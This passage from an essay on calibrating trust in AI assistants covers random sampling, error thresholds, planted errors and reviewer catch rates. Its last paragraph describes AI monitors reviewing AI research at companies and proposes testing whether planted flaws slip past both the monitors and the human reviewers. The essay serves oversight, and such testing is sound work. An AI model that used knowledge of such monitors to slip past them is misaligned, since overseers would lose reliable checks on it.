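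She should still look up answers she doubts, because they are somewhat more likely to be wrong, but she should record those checks separately. If she doubted answers at the rates Shaw and Nave observed in their puzzle experiment, she would look up about 16 doubtful answers a week and find 1.6 errors. Combining these checks with 20 random ones would give an apparent error rate of 6.7%, well above the true 4% and above her break-even rate of 5%.

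If 60 random checks find no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 4.9%, just below break-even. At 20 checks a week, this takes three weeks. She has to set the number of checks in advance. If she instead kept checking until she had 60 correct answers in a row, she would eventually get them even from an assistant with a 6% error rate, after about 670 checks on average.

Sixty clean checks are a demanding test. An assistant with a 4% error rate, which she is right to use unchecked, would pass only 9% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that 4% is below 5% would usually take more than 1,000 checks. She can accept less certainty than that, because at an error rate of 6%, leaving an answer unchecked loses her only 0.6 minutes more than checking it. She mainly needs to know whether the error rate has become much too high.

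### Rules for tightening and relaxing

Suppose the analyst treats her 200 weekly answers as one class again, checks 20 at random each week, and switches to checking every answer if she finds too many errors. The right threshold depends on how quickly she wants to notice a rise in the error rate from 4% to 10% and how many false alarms she will accept.

| Errors in 20 checks that trigger full checking | False alarms while the rate is still 4% | Average time to notice a rise to 10% |
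|---|---|---|
| Two or more | Every 5 weeks | 1.6 weeks |
| Three or more | Every 23 weeks | 3.1 weeks |
| Four or more | Every 135 weeks | 7.5 weeks |

These are averages. With a threshold of three, she has a 4% chance of still not having noticed the rise after eight weeks.

False alarms lose her less time than delays in noticing a rise in errors. A week of unnecessary full checking loses her under two hours, while each week of an unnoticed 10% error rate loses her nine hours compared with checking everything. A threshold of four is therefore too lax unless rises to that rate are very rare. Lowering the threshold from three to two would save her about 13 hours per rise but add about 13 hours of false alarms a year, so it makes sense only if such rises happen about once a year or more.

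She also needs a rule for returning to sampling after a week of full checking. She could return if she found no more than ten errors in that week's 200 answers. Her chance of returning after one week would be 82% if the assistant's error rate were still 4%, but under 1% if it had risen to 10%. With this rule and a threshold of three, she would check everything in about 5% of weeks while the error rate stayed at 4%. Under the earlier rule, where a single error sent her back to constant checking, about 40% of her questions fell in periods when she checked every answer.

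She can use the same test to decide when to start trusting a kind of answer she has distrusted. She already checks all 50 answers about rulings each week, so after four weeks she has checked 200. If a better model has cut the error rate to 3%, she will probably find about six errors and can start checking only a sample.

In its guidance *Human review*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, asks organisations to document a sampling method, a sample size, a target accuracy and an acceptable tolerance. It also suggests reviewing cases by hand if automated decisions fall below the tolerance. Each organisation sets its own numbers. The guidance is advice and does not show that such rules work.

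High-stakes answers don't suit sampling. The break-even error rate for contract answers is 0.5%, and the analyst would need about 600 checks without an error to bring the 95% upper limit on the error rate that low. That would take 30 weeks at 20 checks a week, or more than a year if only ten answers a week go into contracts and she checks every one. An assistant that is wrong about registers 1.3% of the time would almost certainly make an error within those 600 checks. She should keep these answers in a separate class and check all of them, which takes half an hour a week and prevents an average of 80 minutes of repairs.

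### Feedback from real and planted errors

An analyst who hears about only a quarter of the errors she misses will think the assistant is better than it is. One remedy is to ask colleagues to report every error they repair. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) similarly proposes that companies using AI in research and development randomly sample AI-generated work and record the defects, their severity, how long people took to discover them, and whether anyone had reviewed the work.

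An AI system's real errors may be too rare to keep people alert or to show how well they check its work. Airports have the same problem with weapons in luggage. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people miss a larger share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. Many airports therefore project stored images of weapons and bombs onto X-rays of real bags, then tell the screener whether she found them. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes threats more common and gives screeners feedback they almost never get from real threats.

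Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the principle with students who searched for rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment, adding trials with known targets raised detection of the ordinary rare targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant change in false alarms. But when all the known targets were of one type, students got better at finding that type but not the other.

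Planting invented court cases in an assistant's answers should therefore make reviewers better at spotting invented cases, but perhaps not at spotting real cases that the assistant has misread. The planted errors also have to look genuine. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, note that some projected threats look artificial, which may make the method less effective. Searching for a letter is also very different from reading a paragraph, so it is uncertain how well the benefit carries over to text.

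Planted errors are already used to measure how well people check an AI system's work, as in Anthropic's test with a dangerous command. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to check the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest. They changed their own ratings 21% of the time after seeing a planted error, only slightly more often than after seeing a correct output (17%), so people can notice an error without acting on it.

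The analyst can use her catch rate to correct her estimate of the assistant's reliability. If she finds errors in 4% of the answers she checks, but catches only 60% of planted errors, the true error rate is probably closer to 6.7%. Measuring the catch rate takes time. If a colleague planted two errors a week and she caught 18 of the first 20, she would know after ten weeks only that her catch rate was probably between 68% and 99%.

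### Checks that do not share the system's errors

A check is of little use if it relies on the source of the error, as the lawyers' check did in *Mata v. Avianca*. A company register or a court's own website is independent of the assistant, but a second AI system is only partly independent, because different models can make the same errors.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, measured how much AI checkers overlap in the errors they catch. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all places where he had deleted information from a paper. Using several systems clearly helped, but the study did not measure false alarms, and real errors may be harder or easier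 to find than planted ones.

The analyst could use a second AI to choose which answers to look up. Suppose it flags 71% of the assistant's errors and, for illustration, 10% of its correct answers. It would flag about 25 answers a week, and nearly six of those would be wrong. Looking up the flagged answers would take her 75 minutes and save her 340 minutes of repairs. Even a checker that flagged 30% of the errors would save her more time than she spent on lookups.

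She should not let the second AI settle the question, because then its false alarms would replace correct answers. Her random sample also has to include answers that the second AI passed, since errors that both systems share will be among those answers. *Flow-by-Flow* makes the general point that cross-checking by several models reduces errors without eliminating them, and that someone still has to establish whether the AI checker is right.

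### Practice without the system

A person who stops checking an AI's work may lose the ability to check it. Marchal and colleagues argue for "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people from this kind of dependence, but they don't test the idea. The colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on whether doctors' unaided skill declines at all, so they can't show how much practice would preserve it.

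The most useful practice for the analyst would be to research a ruling herself before she sees the assistant's answer. This exercises the skill and gives her an independent check on the answer, and comparing the two takes only seconds. If the research takes 15 minutes, doing it once a week takes 13 hours a year. As long as she can catch 90% of errors about rulings, checking all 50 answers saves her nearly three hours a week. The practice would therefore be worthwhile after a better model had let her stop checking rulings only if she would otherwise lose the skill and expected to need it for more than about four weeks a year. Drivers and doctors have a much stronger case for practice because a missed hazard or growth can kill someone.

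### A fresh start when the model changes

A long record with one model is weaker evidence about its successor than about the model itself. As in the earlier example of 1,000 recorded outcomes, a user who pools new results with old ones can take weeks to notice that an update has made the assistant less accurate.

The analyst could instead check the first 60 answers after each known update. If the error rate is still 4%, these checks take her only 36 minutes more than they save. If it has risen to 10%, she has a 73% chance of finding at least five errors, which would alert her to the rise within two days instead of about three weeks. If the rate is still 4%, she has a 9% chance of finding that many errors and doing an unnecessary week of full checking.

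Developers don't always announce changes, so she also needs a way to detect them. She could keep 100 old questions whose answers she has verified and put them to the assistant every month. Comparing the new answers with the verified ones takes little time, and if there were a sudden change in which questions the assistant gets wrong, she would know to start again. Her work will gradually become less like these questions, so she still needs the random checks.

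After an update, she should reassess her trust in the assistant separately for each kind of task, and be ready to raise it as well as lower it. An update might make the assistant better at rulings and worse at registers. Its average error rate could then stay at 4% even though both parts of her policy had become wrong.

### Prompts that make people think first

Many researchers have tried to improve the user's judgement instead of her checking routine. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to pick the ingredient that added the most carbohydrate to a meal and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds, or click before they saw the suggestion. The researchers call these obstacles "cognitive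 forcing functions".

When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people who faced an obstacle. But the obstacles did not improve accuracy overall, as people picked the right ingredient on 57% of all questions with them and 56% without. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that the obstacles lowered people's accuracy from about 72% to 67% on the questions the AI got right. The researchers did not test that difference, but if it held for an assistant that was right 96% of the time, the obstacles would do more harm than good. People also did best on the questions the AI got wrong in the conditions they liked and trusted least, which makes the obstacles hard to keep in use.

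Later results are mixed. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* compared plain advice with three alternatives: advice with a reminder to verify it, advice with uncertain words highlighted, and advice that gave reasons for an answer without stating the answer. The table covers the logic questions where people initially disagreed with the model.

| Form of advice | Followed advice when it was right | Followed advice when it was wrong |
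|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% |

Only the reminder clearly helped people tell good advice from bad, but it did not do so in a second task, where people estimated quantities. The researchers also warn that users may learn to ignore a reminder that never changes.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts on longer work. Its 214 participants reviewed an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some were asked to identify an assumption behind the plan, some to imagine a step failing, and some to do both. None of the prompts significantly reduced over-reliance compared with no prompt. Asking about assumptions led to the most accurate reviews before the researchers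 adjusted for differences among participants and tasks, but the least accurate afterward, so its apparent benefit is not reliable.

### Assistants that adapt to the user's trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested interventions that appear only when a user's trust is very high or very low. Participants answered 30 questions in a row. For each question, they gave an initial answer, saw the AI's prediction and stated confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust from 0 to 10. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms.

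In cases where a doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's, doctors accepted 26% of wrong AI diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct AI diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. This part of the study had only 20 doctors, and the researchers observed their trust instead of assigning it, so something other than trust may explain part of these differences.

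The interventions had fairly large effects. When trust was below 5, an explanation supporting the AI's answer reduced wrongful rejections by 13% to 31%, depending on the task and on how well the AI's stated confidence matched its accuracy. When trust was above 8, a list of reasons why the AI might be wrong reduced wrongful acceptances by 10% to 23% and made final decisions 8% to 20% more accurate. A forced ten-second pause at high trust also helped, but a message at low trust that the AI was "thinking" did not. Showing explanations all the time worked less well, and constant supporting explanations made doctors less accurate.

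A smaller test used a real language model, with 30 people in each group. At moments of very high or low trust, accuracy was 67.8% with the interventions and 58.4% without them.

An ordinary assistant doesn't know how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from each session's history but couldn't do so accurately. Their participants also learned the truth after every question, which few users do. High trust is appropriate if the system deserves it, so an assistant that argued against itself whenever trust rose above 8 could push a well-calibrated user towards disuse. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this, and also warn that knowledge of a user's trust could be used to manipulate her. It would be safer to intervene when the user's trust doesn't match the error rate in her random checks.

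### Dividing cases instead of judging together

A more basic objection is that people and AI systems often do worse together than the better of them would alone. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people with AI help picked the right ingredient 56% to 57% of the time, while the AI alone was right 75% of the time. On the logic questions in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, people were right 36.0% of the time alone and 46.1% with advice that was right half the time. If they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's, they would have been right 62.1% of the time.

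*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found the same pattern on average across 106 experiments. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) studied radiologists and concluded that it is usually best to give each case to either the radiologist or the AI alone, unless people can learn to use AI predictions better.

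These results count against graded trust, in which a person weighs each answer against her own opinion. They support scope-limited trust, which is a way of dividing cases. They are weaker evidence about checking, because a person who looks up an answer in a register isn't combining two opinions. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* asked participants not to consult other sources, so they could not check answers this way.

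Dividing cases well between people and an AI requires knowing in advance which will do better on each. On the questions the AI got wrong in the meal experiment, people working alone picked the right ingredient 49% of the time. If those questions had gone to people and the rest to the AI, the combined score would have been about 87%. In practice, nobody knows beforehand exactly which questions the AI will get wrong. A division based on broad kinds of task captures only part of the gain and can go out of date, so whoever makes it still needs to check a random sample of the cases the AI handles alone.

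### Whether the policy costs more than it saves

At a steady 4% error rate, random checks and false alarms would make the analyst lose about 17 minutes a week more than if she checked nothing, or 15 hours a year. But the checks would help her notice a rise in errors sooner. Suppose the error rate rose to 10%. Without random checks, if she took ten weeks to notice, she would lose 100 hours compared with checking everything from the start. With random checks and a threshold of three, she would lose about 28. The policy therefore saves time overall if such a rise happens at least once every five years or so.

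Random sampling is not worth the trouble for someone who asks ten questions a week. That person would need six weeks to make 60 checks even if they checked every answer, and they would lose only half an hour a week if the error rate rose to 10% unnoticed. A simpler policy would be to look up anything important and accept the risk on the rest. Most casual users of chatbots are probably in this position, so they are not complacent just because they keep no record of errors.

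### Who can keep the rule

A person who sets a checking rule for herself can also suspend it, and in most weeks nothing bad will happen if she does. Habit may help her keep the rule. Pyae suggests, based on self-reported evidence, that frequent chatbot users check answers out of routine rather than distrust. If so, the habit might survive a rise in trust. A person can make the routine easier to keep by having a script choose the 20 answers and by sending the results to someone who will notice if they stop arriving.

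An organisation can detect a rise in an AI system's error rate much more reliably than one person can, because it can pool checks. Suppose ten analysts each check 20 answers a week and tighten their policy whenever the 200 pooled checks turn up 14 or more errors. They would notice a rise in the error rate from 4% to 10% in the first week 94% of the time, with a false alarm in about 3% of weeks. One analyst working alone with a threshold of three errors would notice it in the first week 32% of the time. Pooling also gives a more precise estimate of how many planted errors analysts catch. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends aggregating results to get a large enough sample and using a large, representative library of planted threats. Ten analysts who caught 180 of 200 planted errors over ten weeks would know that their joint catch rate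 was probably between 85% and 94%.

An organisation can also make sure that whoever decides whether to do a check doesn't benefit from skipping it. The ICO asks that reviewers have manageable caseloads, proper training and enough independence to influence senior decisions. It also suggests "mystery shopping", which means deliberately giving reviewers misleading information to see whether their review is meaningful.

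Organisations do not always keep such rules either. The ICO reports that human involvement in recruitment that uses AI can vary within a single application process. A hiring manager weighs a successful candidate's score, profile and responses, while another candidate may be rejected with a click because of a low automated score. Checking only the successful candidates cannot reveal who was wrongly rejected.

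AI companies face the same problem with their own agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) notes that AI monitors already do most of the reviewing of AI research and development at these companies, passing possible problems to people. It proposes measuring how many planted flaws get past both the monitors and the human reviewers, and says that nobody has yet run or published a comparable test of those reviewers. A company that skips this test, like an analyst who never draws her sample, cannot tell whether the system is reliable or the checks have stopped working.
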